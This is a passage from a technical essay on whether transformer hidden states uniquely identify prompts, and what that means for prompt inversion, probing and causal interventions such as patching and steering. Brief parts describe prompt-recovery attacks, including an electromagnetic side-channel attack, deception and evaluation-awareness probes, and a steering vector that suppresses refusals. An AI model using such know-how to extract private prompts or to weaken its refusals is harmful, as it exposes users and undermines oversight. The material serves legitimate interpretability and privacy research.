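| Słowikowski and Majewski | Last-layer states at every position | Model weights | 10% to 97.5% of prompts, depending on settings and texts |
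| Vec2Text | One text embedding | A trained inverter and a way to embed drafts | Approximate |
| Morris, Zhao and colleagues | One list of next-token probabilities | A trained inverter | Approximate |
| Nazir and colleagues | Several lists of next-token probabilities | A trained inverter | More exact matches, no guarantee |

*PTP* (2026), short for previous-token prediction, describes a more recent inverter that aims to recover prompts almost exactly. To train it without real prompts, the researchers start the target model from each token in its vocabulary and record the continuations. They note that recovering the exact tokens, but not the meaning, requires access to the target model's tokeniser.

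An inverter also learns what texts usually look like, so it can fill gaps with plausible guesses. These guesses help with ordinary sentences but may produce fluent text that is wrong. The position-by-position searches check every token against the model, so they don't accept a token just because it is plausible.

### From every state to a single state

SIPIT's success is weak evidence that the last-token state alone identifies the prompt. In the three-token toy model, the 27 prompts of length three have only nine different last-token states. For example, "cat dog cat" and "dog cat cat" both end in the state 2.5. SIPIT still recovers all 27 prompts, because "cat" and "dog" already give different states at the first position.

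This can also happen in a real architecture. In a model with rotary positions and no start token, the prompts "no" and "no no" always have the same last-token state. SIPIT would tell them apart immediately, because the state matrix has one row for "no" and two for "no no".

SIPIT requires only that different tokens after the same prefix produce different states at their own position. This is the easier case of the injectivity theorem because attention doesn't have to carry an early difference to the last position. Nikolaou and colleagues write that SIPIT's success "confirms empirically that collisions do not occur in practice", but the evidence for last-token states comes from the distances they measured, not from SIPIT.

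They do say elsewhere that SIPIT needs the states at every position, and leave efficient recovery from the final state to future work. Later descriptions sometimes fail to separate these two cases. Słowikowski and Majewski, for instance, write that their method "applies directly" to services that return embeddings from GPT-type models. Such a service typically returns one vector for the whole text, but their method needs one for each token.

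If only the last state is available, the search cannot proceed token by token, because that state depends on the whole prompt and cannot be compared with a guess at the first token alone. Checking a complete guess takes one run of the model, but the number of complete guesses grows exponentially with the prompt's length.

Trained inverters can still recover part of the text. In *Rep2Text*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to convert one last-token state into several vectors that a second language model can read as if they were token embeddings. The second model then writes a reconstruction of the prompt. They trained the network on 640,000 Wikipedia passages and tested it on 1,000 others.

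For passages of 16 tokens, the method recovered roughly half the tokens. ROUGE-1 scores, which measure how many individual words two texts share regardless of order, ranged from 0.45 to 0.64 across combinations of models. Gemma-7B's states were the easiest to invert, and a larger decoding model did not reliably improve recovery. In one case, the inverter recovered the subject and most of the phrasing of a passage about film submissions to the 37th Academy Awards, but it changed 37th to 80th and 18 films to 14.

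Longer passages were harder to recover. With Llama-3.1-8B, the ROUGE-1 score fell from about 0.60 for 8 tokens to 0.36 for 64. With the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, it fell from 0.46 for 16 tokens to 0.30 for 128 and stayed there for 256. Some of the remaining overlap probably comes from common words such as "the" and "of", which unrelated passages also share. But when Zhao and colleagues trained the inverter on states paired with unrelated passages, its performance collapsed, so the original inverter was not merely guessing typical Wikipedia text.

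If an inverter got 8 of 16 tokens right and someone knew which ones, about 10⁴¹ combinations would remain for the other eight in Llama-3.1-8B. Zhao and colleagues tried to correct wrong tokens step by step by running the model on each draft and comparing its last-token state with the target. They retrained Vec2Text, which does this with text embeddings, and let it revise its drafts 50 times, but the revisions brought almost no improvement and sometimes made the text worse. They suggest that the last-token state gives less useful feedback for editing than a text embedding does.

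Their result and the one for Badger's decoder measure how well particular methods perform, so neither sets a limit on what the state contains. A better method might recover short prompts exactly. But when prompts are long enough and states are stored at 16-bit precision, some different prompts must produce the same last state, so no method can always recover the right prompt from that state alone.

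More recent work on single states also aims for only approximate recovery. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) describes an attack that estimates a hidden state of Llama-3.2-1B from electromagnetic measurements. An inverter trained on 2.68 million pairs of prompts and states then converts the estimate, a single vector of 2,048 numbers, into text. The stated goal is to recover the prompt's meaning, even when its wording is unlike anything in the inverter's training data.

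## What can a probe show if every property of the input is there to be read?

Most researchers who study hidden states want to know one property of the prompt, such as its topic or language, and they train a probe to predict it. If the last-token state identifies the prompt, a perfect probe exists for every property of the prompt, including properties that nobody would expect a language model to represent.

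### The perfect probe

Let r(s) be the last-token state of a prompt s. Because r is injective, there is a function g that turns each state back into its prompt, so g(r(s)) = s. For any property p, define the probe

q(h) = p(g(h))

Then q(r(s)) = p(s) for every prompt s, so the probe is always right. The property can be the topic of the text, or whether the text has an odd number of letters. It can even be the first bit of the text's cryptographic hash, which changes unpredictably when someone alters a single character.

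The argument doesn't limit how large q is or how long it takes to run. One version of q is a table of every state and its correct answer, which would have about 33 trillion rows for three-token prompts and a vocabulary of 32,000. Another is a short program that runs the model on each prompt in turn until the state matches, which could take 33 trillion runs. Training a probe on a few thousand examples is unlikely to produce anything equivalent.

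Small datasets can hide this difference. In the toy model with the states 0, 0.01, 1 and 1.01, the four prompts have 12, 10, 12 and 11 letters. A single cut-off at 1.005 picks out the one prompt with an odd number of letters, although no single cut-off can separate English from French. The cut-off works for odd and even only because there are so few prompts. A linear probe on states of 4,096 numbers can likewise fit any yes-or-no labels on up to 4,097 prompts, unless the states happen to line up in a special way. Researchers therefore score probes on prompts left out of training.

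In principle, a probe needs only one number from each state to tell the states apart. Projecting a state h onto a direction u gives the number u·h. Two different states get the same number only if u is perpendicular to the difference between them. For each pair of states, these directions have measure zero, and there are finitely many pairs, so a random direction almost surely gives every state a different number. For example, the direction (1, 0.5) sends the points (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) to 0, 1, 0.5 and 1.5. The direction (1, 1) fails because it sends both (1, 0) and (0, 1) to 1.

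That one number would need about 45 bits to distinguish all 33 trillion three-token prompts, even if their projected values were evenly spaced. If the values fell at random, it would need roughly 90 bits, because some pairs would be very close together. A 16-bit number can distinguish at most 65,536 prompts.

The theorem also covers networks with random weights, so a perfect probe for topic exists even for a model that has never been trained. All the knowledge about topics is then in the probe. Hewitt and Liang report a milder version of this effect in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They probed ELMo, an older language model with two recurrent layers, for parts of speech such as noun and verb. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the first layer and 96.6% on the second. It still scored 96.3% when they replaced the trained layers with an untrained recurrent network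 on top of ELMo's word vectors. When the probe was a small neural network, it scored 97.1% on the untrained version and 97.0% on ELMo's second layer.

### The same conclusion in 2020

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues drew this conclusion for probing in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), five years before the injectivity theorem. They studied BERT, a transformer in which every position can attend to the whole sentence. They assumed that no two positions, in the same sentence or in different ones, have the same state. They argued that an exact coincidence is infinitesimally unlikely because there are countably many sentences but uncountably many vectors.

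The counting argument makes the assumption plausible but does not prove it, because a model computes its states by a rule rather than drawing them at random. The same argument applies to a model with rotary position embeddings and no start token, yet that model gives "no" and "no no" the same last-token state. Nikolaou and colleagues proved the assumption for decoder-only transformers, but only for the last position, since earlier states do not depend on the whole prompt.

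Pimentel and colleagues combine their assumption with the data-processing inequality, which states that no computation on data can increase its mutual information with anything else. Let S be the sentence and T a property such as the part of speech of one of its words. Then

I(T;S) ≥ I(T;BERT(S)) ≥ I(T;BERT⁻¹(BERT(S))) = I(T;S)

The first inequality holds because BERT computes its states from the sentence, and the second because the inverse computes the sentence from the states. The first and last terms are the same, so all the terms are equal. The states therefore contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does.

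This changes the advice on how complex a probe should be. Many researchers preferred simple probes, because a complex one might learn the task by itself. But any probe gives a lower bound on the mutual information between T and a state R:

I(T;R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T|R)

Here H_q(T|R) is the probe's average error in bits, meaning the average −log₂ of the probability it gives to the correct answer. The most accurate probe gives the tightest bound, so it is the best one for estimating mutual information, however complex it is. Yet a perfect probe would only show how far a sentence determines its words' parts of speech, which is a fact about language, not BERT. Pimentel and colleagues accept this consequence and call the search for syntax in BERT's states nonsensical in this sense.

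They ran the experiment anyway, using a multilingual version of BERT and eleven languages. For each estimate they trained 50 neural probes and kept the best. As a baseline they used fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. The gain is the uncertainty remaining with fastText minus the uncertainty remaining with BERT. The table shows results for four of the languages, in bits per word.

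| Language | Uncertainty about part of speech | Left with fastText | Left with BERT | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 3.04 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| English | 3.61 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Tamil | 3.15 | 0.47 | 0.58 | −0.11 |
| Turkish | 3.03 | 0.23 | 0.36 | −0.13 |

BERT did better than the baseline in only five of the eleven languages. For dependency labels, which name the grammatical relation between two words, it did better in all eleven, but the largest gain, in English, was about 12% of the total uncertainty.

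Under the assumption made by Pimentel and colleagues, a true gain cannot be negative. BERT's state determines the word, and the word determines its fastText vector, so the state must contain at least as much information as the vector. They attribute the negative figures to limited training data, which made it hard for probes to extract the word from BERT's states. The experiment was meant to estimate mutual information, but its results depended heavily on how easily a probe could extract the property. Pimentel and colleagues recommend that researchers define this ease of extraction and study it directly.

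### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang had already proposed a way to separate what is easy to extract from what a probe can memorise. They pair the real task with a control task, in which every word in the vocabulary gets a random tag and keeps it wherever it occurs. "Love" might always count as a number and "blind" as a preposition. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising them word by word. They define

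selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

On ELMo's first layer, probes with nearly identical accuracy differed greatly in selectivity.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network can learn almost any assignment of tags to words, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence of how ELMo arranges grammatical information. The linear probe is slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but its selectivity is lower there (26.0, compared with 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be more accurate on the first layer because word identities are easier to extract there, not because that layer represents grammar better.

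A control task assigns each word a random tag. The tag is then a function of the word, so a state that identifies the word contains the random tag just as it contains the real one, although Hewitt and Liang write that only the probe itself can learn a control task. They acknowledge that if the states are lossless, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough data can learn any task. When both properties are present, selectivity therefore compares how easy they are to learn. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, goes further and takes high selectivity to mean that the states genuinely encode the property, which is misleading if "encode" means "contain".

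Pimentel and colleagues object that selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising, even though learning which words are nouns is part of knowing a language. They also point out that the control task gives each word a single tag, whereas an English word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. The control task therefore differs from part-of-speech tagging in more than the randomness of its labels.

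*Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a prompting-based probe that scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. By this measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other experiments had pointed to the opposite conclusion. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that random labels cannot already be encoded in the states. Randomising the states instead of the labels does not avoid the problem, since *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) finds the two kinds of control equivalent.

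### Description length

A probe may reach high accuracy only after a lot of training or with many parameters. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, include this effort in the score. They imagine that Alice has the states and their labels, Bob has only the states, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible.

In the online version, Alice sends a first block of labels uncompressed. She and Bob each train the same probe on that block, and she uses its predictions to compress the next block. They then retrain on all the labels sent so far and continue until Bob has everything. The total length in bits is

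L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ P(next block)

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, K is the number of possible labels, and P(next block) is the probability that the current probe gives to the correct labels in the next block.

Suppose we encode eight yes-or-no labels in blocks of two, two and four. The first block takes 2 bits. If the property is easy to learn, a probe trained on those two examples might give each correct answer in the second block a probability of 90%, which takes 0.15 bits per label. After four examples, it might give each correct answer in the third block 99%, which takes 0.014 bits per label. The total is about 2.4 bits. If the labels are hash bits, the probe stays at 50% on every new prompt and the total is 8 bits. With an even split of labels, the mutual information between state and label is one bit in both cases.

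Voita and Titov also use a variational code, in which Alice sends the probe's weights explicitly:

L = KL(β‖α) + the average cost of the labels given the weights

Here α is a distribution over weights that Alice and Bob agree on in advance, β is the distribution after training, and the KL divergence measures how far training moved the distribution. A probe with a simple rule has a low first term.

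They applied both codes to Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech tags and random tags. The table gives the online code lengths. A code that ignores the states and treats all tags as equally likely would need about 5,100 kilobits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Length, real tags | Length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kilobits | 302 kilobits |
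| First layer | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kilobits | 515 kilobits |
| Second layer | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kilobits | 717 kilobits |

For the word vectors, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the random tags took far more bits to encode. Accuracy also depended on the probe's settings. Voita and Titov tried ten settings on this layer. Accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight of them, while the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

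Code length also separates trained networks from untrained ones more clearly than accuracy does. On a second dataset, probes reached 97.8% accuracy on ELMo's first layer and 95.7% on a layer with random weights, while the code lengths were 192 and 294 kilobits. If both layers give every sentence a different representation, training has added no information about parts of speech but has made that information easier for a probe to learn. Researchers still use this kind of probe, for example in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025).

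But description length depends on the learner. An ordinary neural probe can't compress labels that are bits of a hash, but if Alice and Bob agree in advance on a program that inverts each state and computes the hash, the labels take almost no bits to send. Results can also depend on the code. Voita and Titov found that their two codes agreed, but they cite earlier work on images by Blier and Ollivier in which the variational code performed far worse than the online one.

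A long code can also mean that the information is missing. ELMo's word vector for "love" is the same in every sentence, so it does not determine whether the word is a noun or a verb in a given sentence. Voita and Titov say this is why even an untrained layer that mixes in context gives a shorter code than the word vectors alone.

### Usable information

Xu and colleagues write the reader into the definition. For a class V of predictors, the usable information that X provides about Y is

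I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average error, in bits, that any predictor in V can achieve when it has X, and H_V(Y) is the lowest without X. The usable information is the difference, H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X). If V contains every possible function, this difference is ordinary mutual information. For a smaller class, the data-processing inequality no longer holds, so computing on X can increase the usable information. Later layers of a language model can therefore make a property easier to extract, although no layer adds information about the prompt.

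In one experiment, Xu and colleagues used videos of moving digits whose motion was fully deterministic. Every pair of frames has the same Shannon mutual information, so that measure can't be used to recover their order. But frames close together in time had more information about each other that a neural network could use, and with this measure the researchers could recover the order of frames fewer than nine steps apart.

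A probe can fail to find a property that the states still contain, as another experiment shows. Several methods for fair machine learning train a network to hide a sensitive attribute, such as race or gender, from a second network that tries to predict it. On three datasets, this training hid the attribute from the class of predictors it used, but other classes could still extract it.

Usable information is also easier to estimate than mutual information, which is hard to estimate for vectors with many entries. Xu and colleagues prove an upper limit on the error in estimating usable information. For typical classes of limited complexity, this limit shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of examples, so four times as many examples halve it.

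*Conditional probing* (2021) uses the same framework to repair comparisons with a baseline such as fastText. Both probes receive the baseline B, and only one also receives the hidden state R:

I_V(R → Y | B) = H_V(Y|B) − H_V(Y|B,R)

The exact value cannot be negative, because a probe given both inputs can ignore the state, so a figure like the −0.13 bits for Turkish could only come from estimation error.

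The result depends on the choice of V. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that states that encode a property in a highly non-linear way can contain a lot of information about it, little of which is usable. The same states would score higher with a larger class, and a class that includes the inversion program would recover everything. The choice should therefore depend on the purpose. A privacy assessment should assume the strongest attacker one can reasonably expect, while someone who plans to monitor a model with a linear probe needs to know what linear probes can extract. Whichever class is chosen, finding out whether the model itself uses the property requires interventions.

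### What a failed probe rules out

Nikolaou and colleagues write that if probes or inversion methods fail, "it is not because the information is missing". Under the theorem's assumptions, this is correct for any property that the prompt determines, provided the probe reads the exact last-token state. The failure must then come from the type of probe, its training data or its training procedure. For example, if a probe trained to distinguish odd from even letter counts scores 50% on new prompts, this does not show that the model has discarded the spelling.

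But the statement is equally true of the topic, the letter count and the hash, and of an untrained network, so it cannot support the claim that the model has worked out a property the probe failed to find. A failed probe is evidence about how the states are arranged, especially if the same type of probe succeeds on another property with the same amount of data. In the toy model, a single cut-off finds the subject but not the language, which correctly indicates that the states are grouped by subject.

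The statement also does not apply to everything that researchers probe.

| What the probe reads | Can information about the prompt be missing? |
|---|---|
| Last-token state, exact arithmetic | Almost surely not |
| State at an earlier position | Yes, anything that depends on later tokens |
| Last position before the first attention layer | Yes, everything except the last token and its position |
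| Average of the states at several positions | Possibly, since the theorem does not cover averages |
| Last-token state at 16 bits | Yes, for some prompts |

For example, in a causal model, the state at "love" is identical in "love is blind" and "love your neighbour", so a probe of that state cannot distinguish the noun in the first prompt from the verb in the second. Properties that the prompt does not determine can also be missing from the states. If two people type the same prompt, a probe cannot identify from its states which of them typed it.

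Finite precision limits the claim further. Beyond a certain length, some prompts must share the same 16-bit last-token state, and a probe must give the same answer for all prompts that share a state. Barbero and colleagues found a more natural case in Gemma 7B, where the last-token states for strings of ones became nearly identical as the strings grew. A probe may fail to count the ones in a very long string because the last-token state no longer contains the count, even though the state matrix still does.

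States can also be distinct but too close together for an ordinary probe to tell apart. A linear probe gives a state h the score w·h, so the scores of two states a distance m apart differ by at most m times the length of w. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair that Nikolaou and colleagues found was 0.001 apart. For a probe to give 12% confidence on one of these prompts and 88% on the other, its scores must differ by about 4, so w must have a length of at least about 4,000. Researchers usually penalise large weights to prevent overfitting, which would discourage such a probe.

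One can test directly whether the stored states are missing information. If a search such as SIPIT recovers the prompts from them, the states contain every property of those prompts at the stored precision. This test applies only to the full state matrix, because SIPIT needs the state at every position. For the last-token state alone, one can look for pairs of prompts that differ in the property but have identical stored states. Such a pair proves that the information is missing for those prompts, but failing to find one in a sample is only weak evidence that the information is always present.

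### Probing for what a model will do

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) takes hidden states from a chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer, and patches them into runs where the model answers directly. This sometimes leads the model to solve the task. The paper uses probes to try to predict from a state whether its patch will succeed, which is not a property of the text.

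Probes are scored by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen successful state above a randomly chosen failed one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. A probe can do well without detecting anything specific to a state, because patches from early positions succeed more often than patches from late ones. If 80% of early states and 20% of late states succeeded, with equal numbers of each, a probe that extracted only the position would reach an AUROC of 0.80.

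To remove this effect, the paper adapts Hewitt and Liang's control tasks. One control shuffles the success labels among states at the same position, so each position keeps its success rate but the labels no longer match individual states. In the example, a probe trained on the shuffled labels could still reach about 0.80. Selectivity is the real probe's AUROC minus the control probe's. It was positive for all 50 probes at the layers the paper focuses on, with a mean of 0.284 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.263 for Qwen-2.5-7B. Since AUROC can't exceed 1, the control probes must have averaged less than about 0.74 in both models.

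Injectivity alone does not predict this result. It guarantees that some function of the state separates successes from failures, but not that a trained probe will find one that works on new examples. The probes therefore show that successful and failed states at the same position differ in a way that is fairly easy to detect, but they do not show what the difference is. It could be question difficulty, since some questions within a task may be easier than others, and their states might succeed more often at every position. Shuffling labels within a position does not rule this out, because a probe trained on the real labels can still use question difficulty.

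A selectivity of zero would not have shown that the states contained no information about success. When the model always picks the most likely token, the patched state and the direct prompt together determine the outcome, so anyone with the model can use it as a perfect probe for success by applying the patch and running it.

A question's difficulty is a property of the input, whereas whether the model answers it correctly also depends on what the model does with that input. Injectivity does not distinguish the two, because if a model's answer is a fixed function of the prompt, the last-token state after the first layer already determines that answer, although the model has not yet computed it. The states of a different model determine it too. Finding information about an answer in a state therefore does not prove that the model has already reached that answer.

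Suppose researchers want to know whether a model judges a statement to be true. They collect 1,000 statements, and the model classifies 950 correctly. A probe that detects only whether the statements are true will agree with the model 95% of the time. Researchers can use the other 50 statements to distinguish this probe from one that detects the model's judgement, which should match the model's errors. A useful test set would contain many statements that the model misclassifies.

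The same problem arises with probes for deception or for evaluation awareness, meaning a model's recognition that it is being tested. If researchers train a deception probe on prompts that tell a model to lie and prompts that tell it to be honest, the probe can score 100% by detecting the instruction. They need cases where the model sometimes lies and sometimes does not under the same instruction. If the model samples its answers at random, it can lie in one run and not in another after exactly the same prompt. The last-token state of that prompt is the same in both runs, up to rounding, and the program has not yet picked the tokens that decide whether the model lies. A probe on that state can therefore at best estimate how likely a lie is.

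## What does it allow, and not allow, in causal experiments?

To find out whether a state affects what the model writes, researchers have to intervene on it. Injectivity means that an unaltered state comes from exactly one prompt, but most interventions produce states that come from no prompt.

### Swapping states between two prompts

In activation patching, researchers run a model on one prompt, replace some of its internal values with values recorded while it ran on another prompt, and let the computation continue. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses prompts in which two people appear and one then gives something to the other. A shortened example is "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", which a capable model continues with "Juana". For a second prompt, "Tom and Anna found a mango. Tom gave it to", the correct continuation is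 "Anna".

The two prompts use different names and differ in whether the giver is the person mentioned first or second. The expected result depends on how much researchers copy from the second run into the first.

| What researchers copy into the run on the first prompt | Expected next word |
|---|---|
| Nothing | "Juana" |
| The whole last-token state after the last layer | "Anna" |
| Only the part that encodes which person gives | "Kristi" |

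The last row is an interchange intervention, which copies the value of one variable in a proposed algorithm and leaves everything else unchanged. If the model stores the giver's position separately from the names, it should answer "Kristi", as though Juana were the giver. Neither prompt produces that answer without the intervention, so this is a more specific test than copying the whole state.

A variable rarely occupies its own entries in the vector. Researchers therefore use an alignment map φ, an invertible function that converts a state into new coordinates, and assign some of those coordinates to the variable. The altered state is

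ĥ = φ⁻¹(the variable's coordinates from φ(h_source), all other coordinates from φ(h_base))

where h_base is the state from the first prompt and h_source the state from the second. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, describe the usual way to find φ, called distributed alignment search (DAS). It keeps the model fixed and trains φ so that, after each swap, the model gives the answer that the algorithm predicts. The share of new swaps with the predicted answer is the interchange intervention accuracy.

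### What a unique source prompt adds

Nikolaou and colleagues write that invertibility enables "stronger interpretability, probing, and causal analyses". When researchers swap whole states, it lets them describe exactly what they inserted. Because the map is injective, only the prompt about Tom and Anna could have produced the inserted state. If several prompts shared that state, the experiment could not distinguish between them.

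The practical gain is small, because researchers normally record the state from a prompt they chose. The exact description also applies only to the inserted vector, not to the whole run. Suppose researchers replace the last-token state halfway through the layers. In the later layers, the last position still attends to earlier positions, whose states come from the prompt about Juana and Kristi. Only the prompt about Tom and Anna can produce the inserted state, but that prompt doesn't produce the states at the earlier positions. No prompt therefore produces the combination, unless the two prompts differ only in their final token.

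Replacing the states at every position avoids the mismatch, but then the run continues as the second prompt's run would, and researchers learn nothing new. A whole-state swap also transfers every property of the prompt at once, so a change from "Juana" to "Anna" doesn't show how the model represents the giver. Researchers therefore swap parts of states instead.

### States that no prompt produces

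Suppose a model had only 1,000 possible prompts, and no two of their states agreed in any entry. Replacing the first entry of each state with the first entry of every state, including its own, would give a million vectors. Only the 1,000 vectors in which a state keeps its own entry would be natural states, meaning states that some prompt produces.

Grant and colleagues prove more generally that such swaps always produce states within the original set only if the set already contains every combination of the values its states' entries take. Among convex shapes, only boxes aligned with the axes meet this condition. If the natural states fill a disc of radius *r* around the origin, combining the first entry of (*r*, 0) with the second entry of (0, *r*) gives (*r*, *r*), which is 41% further from the centre than the furthest natural state.

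Steering has a similar effect. Researchers often compute the steering vector as the difference between the average states of two groups of prompts. In the toy model with the states 0, 0.01, 1 and 1.01, the difference between the French and English averages is 0.01. Adding it to the state for "The cat sleeps" gives exactly the state for "Le chat dort". The match is exact only because both French states are 0.01 above their English counterparts. If the state for "La soupe bout" were 1.012, the difference would be 0.011, and adding it to either English state would no longer give a French one.

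*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* proves that such exact matches almost surely do not occur in transformers. The proof uses the same method as the injectivity proof, so it is enough to find one parameter setting at which the steered state differs from the candidate prompt's state. For vectors computed from averages, the theorem requires at least two prompts in each group, because with one in each, the vector is the difference between two natural states, and adding it to one gives the other. Someone could also choose a vector to force a match at one position, but the runs then almost surely diverge at the next token.

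For random vectors, the published argument omits the case where the candidate is the original prompt. This case is easy to add because, when all the layers' parameters are zero, the steered and unsteered states differ by exactly the steering vector.

The paper also tested steering on three chat models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. One vector suppressed refusals and another gave the model an "evil" persona, with ten prompts for each. SIPIT recovered the prompts from all the unsteered states. From the steered states, it always failed at the first token. The first state depends on a single token, so trying the whole vocabulary covers every natural state at that position.

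When the researchers chose the nearest token at each position instead of requiring a match, they usually recovered the original prompt, and the unsteered model answered it normally. A steered state can therefore be closest to a particular prompt's state and still lead to behaviour quite different from what that prompt normally produces. In another test, they put up to 64 examples of answered requests before the prompt. With enough examples, the model refused less often, as it did under steering, but its states moved further from the steered ones.

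The theorem rules out exact matches between steered states and natural ones but sets no minimum distance between them. In the altered toy model, the steered state 0.011 is 0.001 away from a natural one. The paper leaves open how close steered states can come to natural ones. Its proof also does not cover rounding, although the experiments gave similar results in a model with 4-bit weights.

A function is surjective if every point in its target space is the output of some input. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (2025) studies this property in trained networks and notes that a surjective model could, in principle, produce any output, including harmful ones. This does not conflict with the results on steering, because a finite set of prompts cannot cover a continuous space of vectors. A network can be surjective onto such a space only if its inputs also vary continuously.

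In the toy model from the recovery example, "cat" is 1, "dog" is 2, and "sat" is 3. When one more token follows "cat", the state is that token's number plus 0.5. If the model accepts any number as input, 1.7 after "cat" produces the state 2.2. But no token has the number 1.7, so no prompt that continues "cat" with one more token produces that state. Surjectivity over continuous inputs guarantees that some sequence of vectors produces a given state, but those vectors may not be token embeddings.

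### How far altered states drift, and when it matters

Grant and colleagues measured this drift in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters for three common methods: adding differences between averages, running DAS, and replacing states with reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a state as a small number of active features. They compared the altered states with natural ones using the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance the points of one set must move to turn it into the other. For all three methods, this distance was larger than the distance between two sets of natural states.

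They point out that drift does not by itself invalidate an experiment. If the later layers ignore the direction in which a state has moved, the output is the same as it would be without the drift. The danger is that an unnatural state may activate a route to the answer that the model never uses on real prompts. They illustrate this with a state of four numbers and a decision that depends on the sign of

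*y* = *h*₁ − *h*₂ + (*h*₃ + *h*₄)/2

In every natural state *h*₁ equals *h*₂, so the two cancel and only the last two numbers matter.

| State | *y* |
|---|---|
| Base: (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1 |
| Source: (3, 3, −1, −1) | −1 |
| Base with the source's second number: (1, 3, 1, 1) | −1 |

The second number never changes the answer on natural inputs, but copying it gives the source's answer, which looks like evidence that this number carries the decision. Grant and colleagues consider such exact cancellation unlikely in real networks, but less exact cancellation could have the same effect.

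Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, built such routes into four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. They added pathways that stay inactive on every test prompt but can become active when an intervention pushes later layers outside their usual range. Switching the pathways off showed whether a successful intervention had depended on them. They ran about 1.4 million interventions on two tasks: choosing "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that", and choosing a singular or plural verb.

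Distance from natural states did not identify interventions that succeeded through the wrong mechanism. On the pronoun task, distance to the nearest natural state gave an AUROC between 0.21 and 0.46, where guessing gives 0.5, so these interventions tended to lie closer to natural states than genuine successes did. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking change alter the model's decision, while a genuine success often needs a larger change.

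A test on later layers worked better. It forces each unit in those layers to stay within its range in natural runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 1.00 when the planted pathways pushed individual units out of range, but between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models when every unit stayed in range and only the combination was unnatural.

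In models without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied on out-of-range activity. This is reassuring about only one kind of failure, because the same check caught at most 2.6% of the planted cases in which every unit stayed in range. There was also an exception in Qwen2.5-7B, when Liu and Chen barred DAS from using the direction it would normally find and the main direction in which the states vary. DAS still succeeded in 154 cases on the verb task, and 49 of those relied on out-of-range activity. Liu and Chen call these candidates because nobody knows the true mechanism in an unmodified model.

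### An alignment map that fits any algorithm

Even if an intervention uses the model's real mechanism, how we can interpret the result depends on the alignment map. Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map can be any invertible function, almost any network can match any algorithm for the task the network solves.

A small example shows how injectivity makes this possible. A network takes two coin flips as input, each heads (H) or tails (T), and outputs whether they match. Its state has two numbers, and it outputs "same" when the first is positive.

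| Coins | State | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| HH | (1, 0) | same |
| TT | (2, 5) | same |
| HT | (−1, 3) | different |
| TH | (−4, 1) | different |

Suppose someone claims that the network stores the first coin in one variable and then compares it with the second. Nothing in these arbitrary states suggests that it does, but an unrestricted map can be a table that converts (−1, 3) into "first coin H, second coin T" and each of the other states into its own pair of coin values.

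To test the claim, we copy the first coin from TH into HT. The coordinates now read "first coin T, second coin T". The inverse map converts this into (2, 5), and the network outputs "same", as the algorithm does. All 16 pairs of base and source pass the test. But the map simply recovers the input, the copying step edits it, and the inverse map looks up the state for the edited input, so the result is no evidence of how the network compares coins. A similar table would also confirm the claim that the network stores the second coin instead.

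This depends on injectivity. Suppose HT and TH shared the state (−1, 3). Copying the first coin into HH should give "same" when it comes from HT and "different" when it comes from TH. The map would receive the same state in both cases and produce the same answer, so it would be wrong in one of them.

Some algorithms also require combinations that no input produces. Suppose we claim that the network stores its answer separately from the coins. Copying "different" from HT into HH creates the combination "coins HH, answer different". The map must then supply an unused state that makes the network answer "different", such as (−7, 2). Sutter and colleagues therefore assume that, for each possible output, every layer has some hidden state that leads to it. That state doesn't have to come from a prompt, so the gaps between natural states give the map more freedom.

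Their theorem has five assumptions:

- There are at most countably many inputs, as with text.
- Different inputs give different states at every layer.
- At every layer, some state produces each output.
- The network has enough units, in the right order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

Nikolaou and colleagues prove that trained transformers satisfy the second assumption, under the conditions of their theorem. Injectivity therefore makes unrestricted causal analyses less informative, because it helps guarantee a perfect score for any algorithm a researcher proposes.

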